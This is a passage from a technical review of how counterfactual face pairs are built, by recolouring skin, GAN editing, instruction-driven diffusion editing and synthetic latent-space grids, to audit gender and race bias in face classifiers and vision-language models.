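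Balakrishnan and colleagues keep the words "gender" and "skin tone" but define them as a casual observer's report of how a face looks. The faces they used were synthetic, so they could not get a real person's gender wrong. They point out that people still readily see the Venus de Milo as female and Michelangelo's David as male. Under this definition, a classifier's task is to predict the observer's report.

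The researchers hired online workers and obtained five ratings of each attribute for every image. For most attributes, the typical spread of the ratings was about a tenth of the scale, which is less than the distance between neighbouring levels. The ratings also showed when an edit had failed. In one case the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the workers saw a man, and the researchers used the workers' judgement.

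The definition suits classifiers well because developers usually train them on labels that onlookers provided. Results that rely on it depend on how a particular group of onlookers saw the people in the photographs, and they support no claim about how those people identify. The definition is also less well supported for race than for gender. The workers rated skin colour, not race, so their agreement does not show that people would agree about race. Kusner and colleagues had earlier suggested studying the perception of race instead of race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people have no shared perception of race, so a researcher still has to define race.

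A more serious difficulty is that perceiving race may involve more than perceiving a few features. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. A researcher there shows people two pictures of a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. She has warts and a pointed hat in only one of them. The audience sees a witch casting a spell in that picture and a woman talking to herself in the other. The meaning of the stick has therefore changed along with the woman's status, though the researcher might think that only her status has changed.

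Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see somebody as white in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. Clothing can therefore change the race that people perceive, although few testers would list it as a racial feature.

A classifier's training labels come from people, whose beliefs can affect how they label an image. If annotators were quicker to call a slight curve of the mouth a smile on a woman's face than on a man's, the classifier could learn to do the same. Onlookers with the same tendency might think the expression had changed between two images with identical mouths. Defining the attribute by how onlookers perceive it lets the tester measure whether an edit worked, but doesn't settle which perceptions belong to the attribute.

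### Treating the attribute as a summary of features

In a more recent reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that features make up the attribute and compare race to the colour red. A bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its redness is still a cause. In the same way, they argue, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing the features and relations that make it up.

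The model from Mossé and colleagues requires an alignment, a rule for which detailed features correspond to each value of the broad attribute. In an image test, the alignment is the tester's list of visible features that stand for the protected attribute. The broad description is exact only if every detailed change that counts as the same broad change has the same effect. For example, "red" would be a poor description of what a bird responds to if it pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet. Mossé and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which nearly all the separate effects are close to their average.

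A tester could check whether a single flip rate for "sex" is a fair summary by changing different features in separate sets of pairs. Suppose one set changes only the facial hair and brow, and another changes only the jaw and lips. If the flip rates are 4% and 5%, a single figure is fair. If they are 1% and 12%, the average of 6.5% is far from both rates, and the tester should report them separately.

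This seems the best reply for a tester, because it turns a dispute about what race and sex are into a list that others can inspect and criticise. It does not show that the list is right, and Mossé and colleagues say that choosing the alignment still takes moral judgement. Kasirzadeh and Smart's checklist is useful here because it includes questions about which theory of the category the designers adopted, whom they consulted and what their choice leaves out.

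### Hair length

The test's result can depend heavily on a single entry in the list, such as hair length. The table gives invented scores for four versions of one smiling face, from a smile detector with a threshold of 0.5.

| Facial features | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Typically female | 0.59 | 0.47 |

A tester who holds hair length fixed compares the two scores within a column. Both short-haired faces get "smiling" and both long-haired faces get "not smiling", so neither pair flips. A tester who counts hair length as part of sex compares the man with short hair, at 0.60, with the woman with long hair, at 0.47, and this pair flips. The detector is the same in both tests, but the first measures whether it reacts to beards, jaws and brows, and the second measures whether it treats a typical-looking man and a typical-looking woman differently.

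Jung and colleagues hold hair length fixed. The case for varying it is stronger if the attribute is defined by how others perceive it, since onlookers probably use hair to judge whether a face is male or female. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that a test must vary everything that belongs to the perception and keep everything else fixed. They add that fixing a feature does not always make two people alike. In their example, a white man and a Black man are arrested in the same largely Black neighbourhood, and a prosecutor might find only the white man's presence surprising. Similarly, short hair is more ordinary on a man than on a woman.

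Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided the choice by varying hair length separately from gender and skin tone, which gave eight versions of each face. Their two gender classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but changing skin tone made no consistent difference. On the parliamentary portraits, where hair length and skin tone vary together, the same classifiers had done worst on darker-skinned women.

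Varying a disputed feature separately is usually the best choice, because the tester can then answer both questions from one set of images. But each added feature doubles the number of versions, so ten features would require 1,024 images of every face. The tester also has to spot the disputed features in advance. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered only after collecting their ratings that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. They note that whether earrings belong to gender depends on the culture. Because nobody had rated the earrings, they could not separate the effect of earrings from that of gender.

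## Making pairs by editing real photographs

Once a tester has listed the features that should change, the most direct way to make a pair is to edit a photograph of a real person. Real photographs resemble the pictures the classifier will receive in use, and if the classifier detects smiles, the true label still applies as long as the edit leaves the smile unchanged. However, editing can leave other differences between the original and the copy, such as slight blurring. Comparing two edited versions with each other, instead of comparing one with the original, reduces this problem.

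The smallest edits only shift the colour of the skin. The largest have a network redraw the whole photograph from a written instruction.

### Recolouring the skin

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, recoloured faces to find out whether skin tone explained the errors that *Gender Shades* had reported. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and converted them to YCrCb, a colour system that stores each pixel as a lightness value Y and two colour values, Cr for redness and Cb for blueness. All three run from 0 to 255. Light and dark skin turned out to have much the same Cr and Cb and to differ almost entirely in Y, so the edit needs only four steps:

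1. Mark a pixel as skin if one colour value lies between 90 and 115 and the other between 140 and 195.
2. Find the most common Y among the skin pixels.
3. Subtract it from the desired Y to get the shift, δ.
4. Add δ to the Y values, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 255 with 255.

The published rule for the first step gives Cr the lower range and Cb the higher one. This looks like a mistake, because skin is reddish and the standard formulas give it a high Cr and a low Cb. The tester should also shift only the marked pixels, or the background will darken with the face.

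Suppose the most common Y is 170 and the tester wants 110, so δ is −60. A cheek pixel falls from 170 to 110 and a highlight from 220 to 160. Every shadow pixel below 60 becomes 0, so the detail in those areas disappears.

Muthukumar and colleagues found that such images often looked unnatural, so they also tried optimal transport. This method changes the image as little as possible while giving its Y values the same distribution as those of a target skin tone. In effect, it ranks the skin pixels by lightness and gives the darkest one the darkest target value, the next darkest the next value, and so on. The results looked more realistic, but each image took 30 seconds to a minute, compared with milliseconds for the simple shift.

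They ran the images through IBM's Watson gender classifier, which in August 2018 correctly classified 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women and 82.5% of the darker-skinned women. Lightening the 212 darker-skinned women corrected the label for 5 of them with the simple shift and 9 with optimal transport. Darkening the 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple shift and two with optimal transport.

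Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. Skin tone clearly does not explain most of the gap, but "minimal" seems to understate its effect. An accuracy of 82.5% implies about 37 errors among the 212 women, so the more realistic method corrected roughly a quarter of them.

They next looked at hair, because most of the misclassified women had short hair. Watson correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. They could not edit hairstyles convincingly, so they cropped the hair out and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. The gap remained. In one version, accuracy was 66.3% for darker-skinned women and 80.6% for lighter-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without hair, but testing new classifiers does not establish whether Watson relied on it.

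Muthukumar (2019), in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, repeated the recolouring with DEX, an open-source gender classifier, and got similar results. Lightening the skin corrected the classification of 8 or 10 of 177 darker-skinned women, depending on the method. The sample was smaller because the face detector that prepares images for DEX had missed 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned ones. A tester who drops such photographs without reporting them leaves out evidence of unequal treatment.

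Recolouring can't alter the shape of a mouth or add an earring, which is a great advantage. It also lets the tester choose the size of the change in measurable units, as Xu did in 2026 when auditing programs that score image quality. Its errors usually come from the mask or the lighting. A rule that selects skin by colour will also select a beige shirt or a wooden door, and it may miss skin in deep shadow. Muthukumar adds that the method ignores how light falls on a face, so it can exaggerate or suppress shading. The parliamentary portraits were an easy case because they were evenly lit.

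### Encoder-decoder editing

Changing a jawline or a brow requires a network that can redraw the face. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes one that lets a user adjust attributes like the sliders on a sound mixer. An encoder E turns a photograph x into a code, and a decoder D rebuilds the photograph from that code and a separate number a, the value of the attribute. If a is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, the tester encodes a man's photograph and decodes it with a = 1.

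This fails if the code itself still contains the person's sex, because the decoder can then rebuild the face without using a, and changing a has no effect. Lample and colleagues therefore trained a third network, a discriminator, to guess a from the code, and trained the encoder to make those guesses fail. For one photograph, the encoder and decoder together minimise

‖D(E(x), a) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − a | E(x)).

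The first term measures how far the rebuilt photograph is from the original. In the second, P(1 − a | E(x)) is the probability the discriminator gives to the wrong value of the attribute, so the total falls as the discriminator becomes more mistaken. The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too large, the code loses other information and the pictures blur, and if it is too small, the attribute stays in the code and moving the slider changes the picture little. Lample and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps and found this gradual increase critical.

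Training needs photographs labelled with the attribute, but it doesn't need two photographs of the same person. The slider can also take values between 0 and 1 or outside that range, which gives a series of faces instead of a single pair.

Lample and colleagues asked online workers whether pictures looked like real photographs and whether an edited face showed the intended attribute. The table gives the percentage who answered yes to the first question and the percentage who chose the intended value of the attribute for the second.

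| | Mouth open or closed | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original looks real | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| Rebuilt face, nothing changed, looks real | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| Edited face looks real | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
| Edited face shows the intended value | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |

In a study by Lample and colleagues, workers nearly always recognised the changed smile, but fewer than a third took the edited picture for a real photograph. They saw the images at only 64 pixels square, which hides many flaws. The researchers did not test whether people still recognised the same person or collect ratings for changes of sex.

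### Gender Slopes

Joo and Kärkkäinen adapted a Fader network for their 2020 audit of commercial image-labelling services. To limit unintended edits, they used a separate program to find the facial skin and pasted only that region of the edited image back into the original photograph, so the hair and background stayed the same. Some attributes go together in the training photographs, such as being a woman and smiling, so they also gave the network sliders for smiling and age, and held these fixed while moving the one for gender or race.

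They trained the gender model on CelebA. Because CelebA contains mostly white faces, they added photographs of celebrities of other ethnicities for the race model. For the test images, they took 129 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and searched for each on Google Images. Many searches returned mostly men or mostly white people, so they repeated them with added words such as "female" and "African American". This gave 64,500 photographs, from which they made more than 300,000 edited images.

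The gender slider ran from −2 for a very feminine face to 2 for a very masculine one, in seven steps. Training had covered only −1 to 1, so faces outside that range were extrapolations. The race slider had five steps. Joo and Kärkkäinen sent the images to Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai, which label what they detect in an image, including occupations.

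For each label, they computed the share of images that received it at each step and divided by the share at the middle step, so every label had the value 1 for a gender-neutral face. They then fitted a straight line through these values. Its slope is the change in the label's frequency per unit on the slider, as a fraction of its frequency at the middle step. Google's slope for "secretary" was −0.14, so if 100 images received this label at the middle step, about 114 would receive it at −1 and about 86 at 1.

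"Nurse" became more common as faces became more feminine on the Google, Amazon and IBM services, with slopes between −0.031 and −0.073. Clarifai had much steeper slopes for "receptionist" (−0.268) and "film director" (0.342), and IBM's slope for "scientist" was 0.254. Positive slopes mean the label became more common as faces became more masculine. These patterns resemble the search results, in which 86% of the nurses were women and 92% of the chief executives were men. Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the services learned their biases from similar web photographs, but they had no access to the training data.

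The services' labels depended less on race than on gender. Across the four services, 68 labels had a statistically significant gender slope steeper than 0.03, compared with 36 for race. Amazon had none for race, and Google had only "beauty", which it gave more often to whiter faces. Clarifai also gave "beautiful", "physician" and "skillful" more often to whiter faces. Some associations went the other way. For example, IBM returned "scientist" more often for faces edited to look Black.

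The comparison between race and gender is weaker than it looks. One unit on the race slider may be a smaller visible change than one unit on the gender slider, and statistical significance is harder to reach with five points than with seven. The editing also left hair unchanged, which loses more of the cues people use to judge race than changing skin and features can provide. The slope records only the net change in a label's frequency, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the census decision tree.

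The slopes are now a historical record, because Google Vision stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" in 2020 and IBM closed Visual Recognition in 2021. Developers can now also ask a general-purpose model to describe a photograph, and testing such a model requires a different design.

### CycleGAN

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of pictures, such as horses and zebras, without matched examples. For a paired-image test, the collections might be photographs of people from group A and group B. CycleGAN trains two translators at once, G from A to B and F from B to A. It has no slider or separate attribute value. Training shapes both translators by reducing three penalties, called losses.

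The adversarial loss penalises G when a discriminator can tell G's output from real photographs of group B. This loss alone does not make the output depend on the input, because a convincing photograph of any person from group B would achieve a low loss. When Zhu and colleagues trained with only this loss to turn street photographs into maps of their contents, the translator produced the same map for every photograph.

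The cycle loss supplies the missing connection. It sends a photograph to the other group and back, and penalises any difference from the original:

‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph from group A and y is one from group B. If G replaced every face with the same stranger, F could not recover the original, and the loss would be large. Zhu and colleagues gave it ten times the weight of the adversarial loss.

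CycleGAN's identity loss, used for some tasks, is computed by giving G, the translator into group B, a photograph that already belongs to group B and penalising any change to it (‖G(y) − y‖). This discourages needless changes of colour. Without it, a translator that turned Monet's paintings into photographs often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. Zhang and colleagues, who used a CycleGAN to change the apparent race of faces, instead penalised the difference between an original and its translation. This penalty discourages the intended change as well as unintended ones, so its weight must be low enough to let the apparent race change.

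None of these losses guarantees that only the protected attribute changes. Suppose many women in the training photographs wear earrings and few of the men do. G can add earrings whenever it turns a photograph of a man into one of a woman, and F can remove them, so the cycle loss stays low. The adversarial loss rewards the earrings because they make the result look more like the photographs of women. The same applies to studio lighting or a red carpet in the background.

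CycleGAN works best for changes of colour and texture. Zhu and colleagues had little success with changes of shape, and their dog-to-cat translator barely altered the dogs. CycleGAN also fails on content missing from its training photographs. Their horse-to-zebra translator made mistakes on a photograph of a horse with a rider because its training photographs contained no riders. A face translator could make similar mistakes with headscarves or wheelchairs if its training photographs contained none.

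### Editing by written instruction

*InstructPix2Pix* (2022) introduced a diffusion model of the same name that edits a photograph according to an instruction such as "make the skin darker". According to *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), each of its training examples contained an image, an instruction and an edited result, all synthesised with the help of the language model GPT-3 and another image editor. A tester can switch from skin tone to age by changing the instruction, without further training.

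Two weights control the edit. At each step of removing noise, the model makes three estimates of the noise: one that uses neither the photograph nor the instruction, one that uses only the photograph, and one that uses both. Training makes this possible by sometimes withholding one or both inputs. If ε stands for an estimate, I for the photograph, T for the instruction and ∅ for a missing input, the model combines them as

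ε(∅, ∅) + s_I [ε(I, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + s_T [ε(I, T) − ε(I, ∅)].

The first bracket is the change in the estimate when the model is given the photograph, and the second is the further change when it is also given the instruction. With both weights at 1, the other terms cancel, leaving ε(I, T), the ordinary estimate. Raising the image weight s_I keeps more of the original but weakens the edit. Raising the text weight s_T strengthens the edit but risks changing too much.

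*SynCDR* (2024) describes choosing these settings to turn photographs of birds into paintings. With a text weight of 10, image weights of 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 all worked reasonably well, but at 1 the edit sometimes changed the bird into another kind. The final choice was 1.2. For faces, the equivalent mistake is changing the person along with the attribute, so a tester should try several weights on a few photographs before editing the rest.

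Jung and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of 720 faces from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of face photographs. Human checkers kept fewer than a third of the pairs. The model tended to remove makeup, which illustrates the main weakness of this approach. When instructed to change one attribute, the model also changes other features it has learned to associate with that attribute.

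*Causal-Adapter* (2026) reports that other text-guided diffusion editors have the same problem and also have difficulty making graded changes. For example, an instruction to enlarge part of a brain scan by a set amount did not produce a change of that size. "Slightly darker skin" is similarly imprecise, so a tester who needs a specific change in skin tone should measure it in the edited image.

In 2025 and 2026, large companies offered general-purpose image models that can edit photographs. Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview, better known as Nano Banana Pro, and OpenAI's gpt-5-image both appear in recent fairness work. These models can follow long instructions with many conditions, but the company hosting a model can change or withdraw it at any time, so the tester should save every image with the exact instruction, the model's name and the date.

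### FOCUS and REFLECT

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana Pro to build FOCUS, a set of 480 images, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations (chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer) and edited each photograph into ten versions, one for each combination of two sexes and five racial groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern).

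Every edit used the same instruction except for the name of the target group. The instruction was to change only the face and preserve the clothing, pose, background, lighting, expression and approximate age, without exaggerating racial features. Hair and accessories could change if the new face would otherwise look wrong. A pixel comparison confirmed that most of the change was in the face, although the expression shifted in about 12% of the images.

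Editing only the face can put a woman's face on a body with a man's build and clothes. To check whether this mismatch explained their results, Chen and colleagues separated images in which the edited face's sex matched that of the person in the source photograph from those in which it did not. Men received higher salary estimates in both sets, by 11.2% where the sexes matched and 14.8% where they did not. This is only partly reassuring, because the men and women in the matched set come from different source photographs and so no longer form pairs.

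REFLECT is the set of tests that goes with FOCUS. It examines vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The five models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024 or 2025.

In the first test, a model was given two versions of the same photograph and had to answer three questions by choosing between them: which person was likely to have a higher income, which was likely to be better educated, and which the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Ten versions of a photograph make 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs gave 2,160 pairs for each question.

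The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while Llama and Qwen had weaker and more mixed preferences. On income, White men often won and Black women lost to nearly every other group. For Gemini, one group won more than nine times out of ten in 79% of the pairings between groups on income, but in only 3% on safety.

These figures overstate how differently the models treat the two people. A forced choice has no "no difference" option, so a model with a tiny but consistent preference will choose the same group every time. In the second test, each model saw one image at a time and picked a salary band or level of education. The models again assigned higher salaries to men than to women, and to White people than to most other groups. But GPT-5 assigned women slightly more education than men, the opposite of its forced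 choices.

In the third test, the one closest to a real decision, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary for a candidate based on a portrait and a short biography. Chen and colleagues combined every portrait with 50 biographies for its occupation, which made 24,000 cases. The gaps in recommended salary were largest for chief executives, and the favored group varied by occupation. With all occupations pooled, race had a statistically significant effect for Llama but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, and sex had no significant effect for any of the three. The differences in recommended pay were therefore less consistent than the clear preferences in the forced choices.

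### When the classifier answers questions

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels and usually returns the same output each time it receives the same image. A vision-language model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. The forced-choice prompts in REFLECT asked the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes", so a model that answers "the man" may be correctly describing a common prejudice. The multiple-choice prompts did not include this request, which may be why GPT-5's answers on education changed direction.

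Chen and colleagues tried describing the two images as the same person in two versions, as two people edited from one photograph, or as two people. Changing the description altered fewer than 3% of the choices. All three prompts kept the request to imagine society's judgment, so the study did not test whether that more important part of the wording affects the choices. A tester who wants to know how a model will treat people in a product should use that product's prompt.

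Small changes can alter many individual answers even when the averages stay about the same. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short reason along with the answer, the chosen salary band changed for 14% of the images. In a separate check, mirroring the photographs changed it for 18%. Mirroring serves as a control because it has nothing to do with sex or race. If changing the apparent sex or race of the person also altered 18% of the answers, that rate would be no evidence of discrimination.

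Image order matters whenever a model is given both images together, because a model that always answers "A" will seem to prefer whichever group the tester puts first. Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person twice. They found no general preference for the first image, but the precaution takes only one more query per pair.

Models may also refuse to answer. Refusals and inconsistent choices, mostly refusals, eliminated 19% of the forced-choice comparisons overall and 35% of those about safety. The share of safety comparisons that remained differed by about 11% between racial groups, so leaving out refusals can hide unequal treatment. If a model estimates a salary for one member of a pair and refuses for the other, the tester should record that as a difference in output.

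### Which method suits which attribute

Recolouring is the best way to change skin tone alone. It changes the tone by a known amount and leaves the expression untouched, which no learned editor is guaranteed to do. The photographs should be evenly lit, and someone should check the masks. If the lighting is uneven, an instruction-driven editor will probably produce more natural shading, but the tester then has to check the rest of the face for unintended changes.

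Changing a person's apparent sex in a photograph means changing the shape of the face, so recolouring isn't enough and CycleGAN is a poor fit. An instruction-driven editor is the practical choice for most testers, with an instruction that lists the features to change and those to keep. Training an encoder-decoder network is worthwhile when the tester needs a graded series of faces, as in *Gender Slopes*, or has to run the same editor again years later.

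The same editors are suitable for changing race when the tester has defined it as a combination of skin tone, hair texture and facial features. Editing only the face, as FOCUS mostly does, keeps the background unchanged but may leave hair that doesn't match the edited face. CycleGAN is still an option for testers who have thousands of similar photographs from each group and can't send them to an outside company. For glasses, beards and other small features, an instruction-driven editor with a mask that limits the edit to that area should change the rest of the photograph least.

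It is worth remaking some of the pairs from any learned editor with a second one. Chen and colleagues did this for 12 of their photographs, using gpt-5-image. For GPT-5, the salary gap between men and women went in the same direction with both editors in all six occupations. For Gemini and Qwen, it did so in only three of the six, no better than chance. With two photographs per occupation, some of that disagreement is surely noise, but a tester using only one editor would not have seen it.

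## Making pairs from synthetic faces

A tester can generate both images in a pair from two slightly different latent codes instead of editing a photograph. This method can produce images of people who are rare in photograph collections, such as men with long hair. But a generated face has no true age, sex or skin tone, so someone has to judge what each image shows.

### Finding a direction in the latent space

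To darken the skin of a generated face, the tester needs to know which way to move its code. Finding that direction takes three steps:

1. Generate several thousand faces from random codes and have people rate the skin tone of each.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the code. It has the form s(z) = n·z + b, where n is a list of weights, one for each number in the code z, and n·z is the sum of those numbers after multiplying each by its weight.
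3. Move the code along n, which gives the faces G(z + αn).

The codes for which s(z) = 0 form a boundary between lighter and darker faces. If a code had only two numbers, the boundary would be a line. With more numbers, it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. The direction n, called the normal, is at right angles to the boundary. Moving along the normal changes the predicted skin tone more than moving the same distance in any other direction. If n has length 1, adding αn to a code raises its score by α.

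The straight line is an approximation. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that an attribute can change at different rates in different parts of the latent space, so steps of the same size may change the face's appearance by different amounts.

Rating the faces with an existing classifier is cheaper than using human raters, but Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided it because the classifier's biases would affect the learned direction. For example, if a gender classifier tends to label short-haired women as men, a "gender" direction learned from its labels will also change hair length.

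### Editing beards and makeup

Denton and colleagues used latent directions to test their smile detector in 2019. They trained both the detector and the generator on CelebA and used an encoder to estimate a latent code for each photograph. For each trait, they fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the codes of 800 photographs with the trait from those of 800 without it. They gave both groups the same share of smiling faces, because otherwise the direction for makeup might also have added a smile.

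They then compared G(z) with G(z + λd), where d is the direction for a trait, scaled to length 1, and λ runs from −1 to 1. Positive values add the trait and negative values remove it. Their main measure was the average change in the detector's score f:

E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))].

They also counted flips from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from flips the other way.

On real CelebA photographs, the detector was 89.3% accurate. It wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with goatees and 6.7% on faces without them. These comparisons can't show whether the makeup or the goatees caused the mistakes.

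When Denton and colleagues edited generated faces, the average score changed roughly in proportion to λ. The average changed more for faces that started near the threshold, with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Some labels flipped even though the edit barely changed how the mouth looked.

This is decent evidence that the detector reacts to something besides the mouth, but weaker evidence about which trait is responsible. Moving along the makeup direction often changed the style or colour of the hair, and moving along a direction sometimes added or removed a beard. The researchers themselves also judged the mouths, and left a larger study with independent raters for later.

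### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues improved on this design by having people rate every test image and by adjusting the directions so that changing one attribute would affect the others less. They also varied several attributes at once to produce a grid of faces, which they call a transect. A transect for hair length and gender, for instance, contains a long-haired woman, a long-haired man, a short-haired woman and a short-haired man who otherwise look alike.

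A small invented example shows how to build one. Suppose a code has just two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the fitted models are

hair score = z₁

gender score = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂.

A positive hair score means longer hair, and a positive gender score means a more feminine face. The two normals are therefore (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

The grid should start from a face that is neutral on both attributes. To find one, the tester projects a random code onto each boundary in turn, moving it to the nearest point where that attribute's score is zero. For example, the code (2, 1) scores 2 on both attributes. Moving it to the hair boundary gives (0, 1), which has a gender score of 0.8. Moving that to the gender boundary gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a hair score of −0.48. The second move partly undoes the first, but the error is smaller than before. Another round gives about (−0.17, 0.13), and further rounds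 bring the code as close as we like to (0, 0), where both scores are zero.

When a code has only two numbers, every starting code ends at the same neutral face. A real code has hundreds, so many different neutral faces are possible even with three boundaries. Balakrishnan and colleagues needed fewer than 50 rounds.

The next step is to lengthen the hair. Adding the hair normal, (1, 0), raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the gender score by 0.6, so the face becomes more feminine. To prevent this, the tester subtracts the part of the hair normal that lies along the gender normal:

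(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

This new direction is at right angles to the gender normal, so moving along it leaves the gender score unchanged. The adjustment is called orthogonalisation. The new direction raises the hair score by 0.64, so the tester divides it by 0.64 to get (1, −0.75), which raises the hair score by 1. The same calculation for gender gives (0, 1.25), which raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the hair score unchanged.

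The table shows the grid that results from moving one step each way from (0, 0), with and without the adjustment.

| Intended face | Hair and gender scores, original directions | Hair and gender scores, adjusted directions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired woman | 1.6, 1.6 | 1, 1 |
| Long-haired man | 0.4, −0.4 | 1, −1 |
| Short-haired woman | −0.4, 0.4 | −1, 1 |
| Short-haired man | −1.6, −1.6 | −1, −1 |

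Without the adjustment, the long-haired man has only slightly long hair and looks only slightly masculine. The short-haired woman is just as ambiguous. The tester most needs long-haired men and short-haired women, because photograph collections contain so few of them.

With more than two attributes, the tester removes the part of each normal that the others share. In the sample faces from Balakrishnan and colleagues, shortening the hair had made people look more masculine, and this orthogonalisation stopped that. It made little difference to skin tone, whose direction was already almost at right angles to the rest. Because the adjustment works on the scores that the linear models predict, people may still see changes that those scores don't reflect.

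### Skin tone and hair length in gender classification

For the main experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to generate 1,000 grids of eight faces, one for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. They had already generated another 5,000 faces to find the directions. Online workers rated all 13,000 images on eight scales, including how fake they looked, with five ratings per scale. The 520,000 ratings took about 10 hours to collect and cost a little over $6,000, at 1.2 cents each.

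The researchers then removed images that looked fake and faces with ambiguous gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentary portraits, leaving 5,335. Many grids must have lost members. The analysis compared error rates between groups of faces instead of counting flips within each grid, so the matching only balanced the groups.

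The researchers tested two gender classifiers built on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They had trained one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. Both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits.

On the synthetic faces, both classifiers still made more mistakes on women than on men, but hair length affected the errors and skin tone did not. A regression that accounted for all the rated features together found clear effects of facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, and a negligible effect of skin tone. These results probably differ from those on the portraits because the portraits included few light-skinned women with short hair.

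A side effect of the generator complicates this result. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard too, perhaps because many of the long-haired men in the training photographs had one. A beard makes a man easier to classify, which probably explains why long hair did not increase the errors on men. The workers had rated facial hair, so the regression could account for it.

The earrings that the generator tended to add to dark-skinned women are a bigger problem, because nobody had rated them. If the classifiers used earrings as a cue for "female", they would have made fewer mistakes on dark-skinned women, which could have hidden a real disadvantage from darker skin. Nobody knows how large this effect was. The finding about hair length is therefore more reliable than the finding that skin tone hardly matters.

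### What this means for the commercial classifiers

Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial classifiers from *Gender Shades*. They explained that companies can change these systems at any time, which would keep others from repeating the experiment, and that their own classifiers had shown similar biases on the portraits.

But similar errors can have different causes. A classifier that relies on hair and one that reacts to skin could both do worst on darker-skinned women in the portraits. The researchers themselves argue against drawing causal conclusions from such photographs for this reason, and it applies equally to comparing their classifiers with the commercial ones.

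The experiment shows that hair length is a plausible explanation for the commercial results and that *Gender Shades* could not rule it out. The tests by Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that both hair and skin tone may have affected the results of IBM's classifier.

The error rates in *Gender Shades* still correctly measure how the systems performed on those portraits. If a classifier labels a short-haired, darker-skinned woman as a man, it has made a mistake whichever feature caused it. All four researchers behind the synthetic experiment listed Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, and Amazon sells its own face-analysis service, Rekognition. That is no reason to reject the result, but it would be good for an independent team to run the same test on commercial systems.

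### Face recognition

A face recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person, so a test needs at least two images of each person. The system can wrongly decide that two pictures of one person show different people (a false non-match) or that pictures of two different people show the same person (a false match).

Liang and colleagues adapted the synthetic method to this task using EG3D, a generator that can turn a head to a chosen angle. They selected 100 varied starting faces and made six versions of each, with one man and one woman who looked White, one of each who looked Black, and one of each who looked East Asian. They then changed the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, which gave 10,200 images of 600 invented people.

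The two images in a recognition pair show faces of the same racial group and gender. For example, one might show a Black woman facing the camera and the other the same woman with her head turned. The protected attribute changes between pairs, with the White and East Asian versions of the same starting face given the same head turn. If a system recognises the White woman across the two poses but not the Black woman, the failure counts against it.

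The set has 48,000 pairs, of which 12,000 are meant to show one person and 36,000 two different people. The 12,000 figure looks inflated. Each invented person has only 17 images, and pairing each starting face with that person's other 16 images would give 9,600 pairs in total. The other 2,400 are probably starting faces paired with themselves, which any system would match.

Generated faces have no real identities to check against, so Liang and colleagues used human judgement to decide whether two images showed the same person. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. The pair ratings and the ratings of single images totalled 555,000 annotations.

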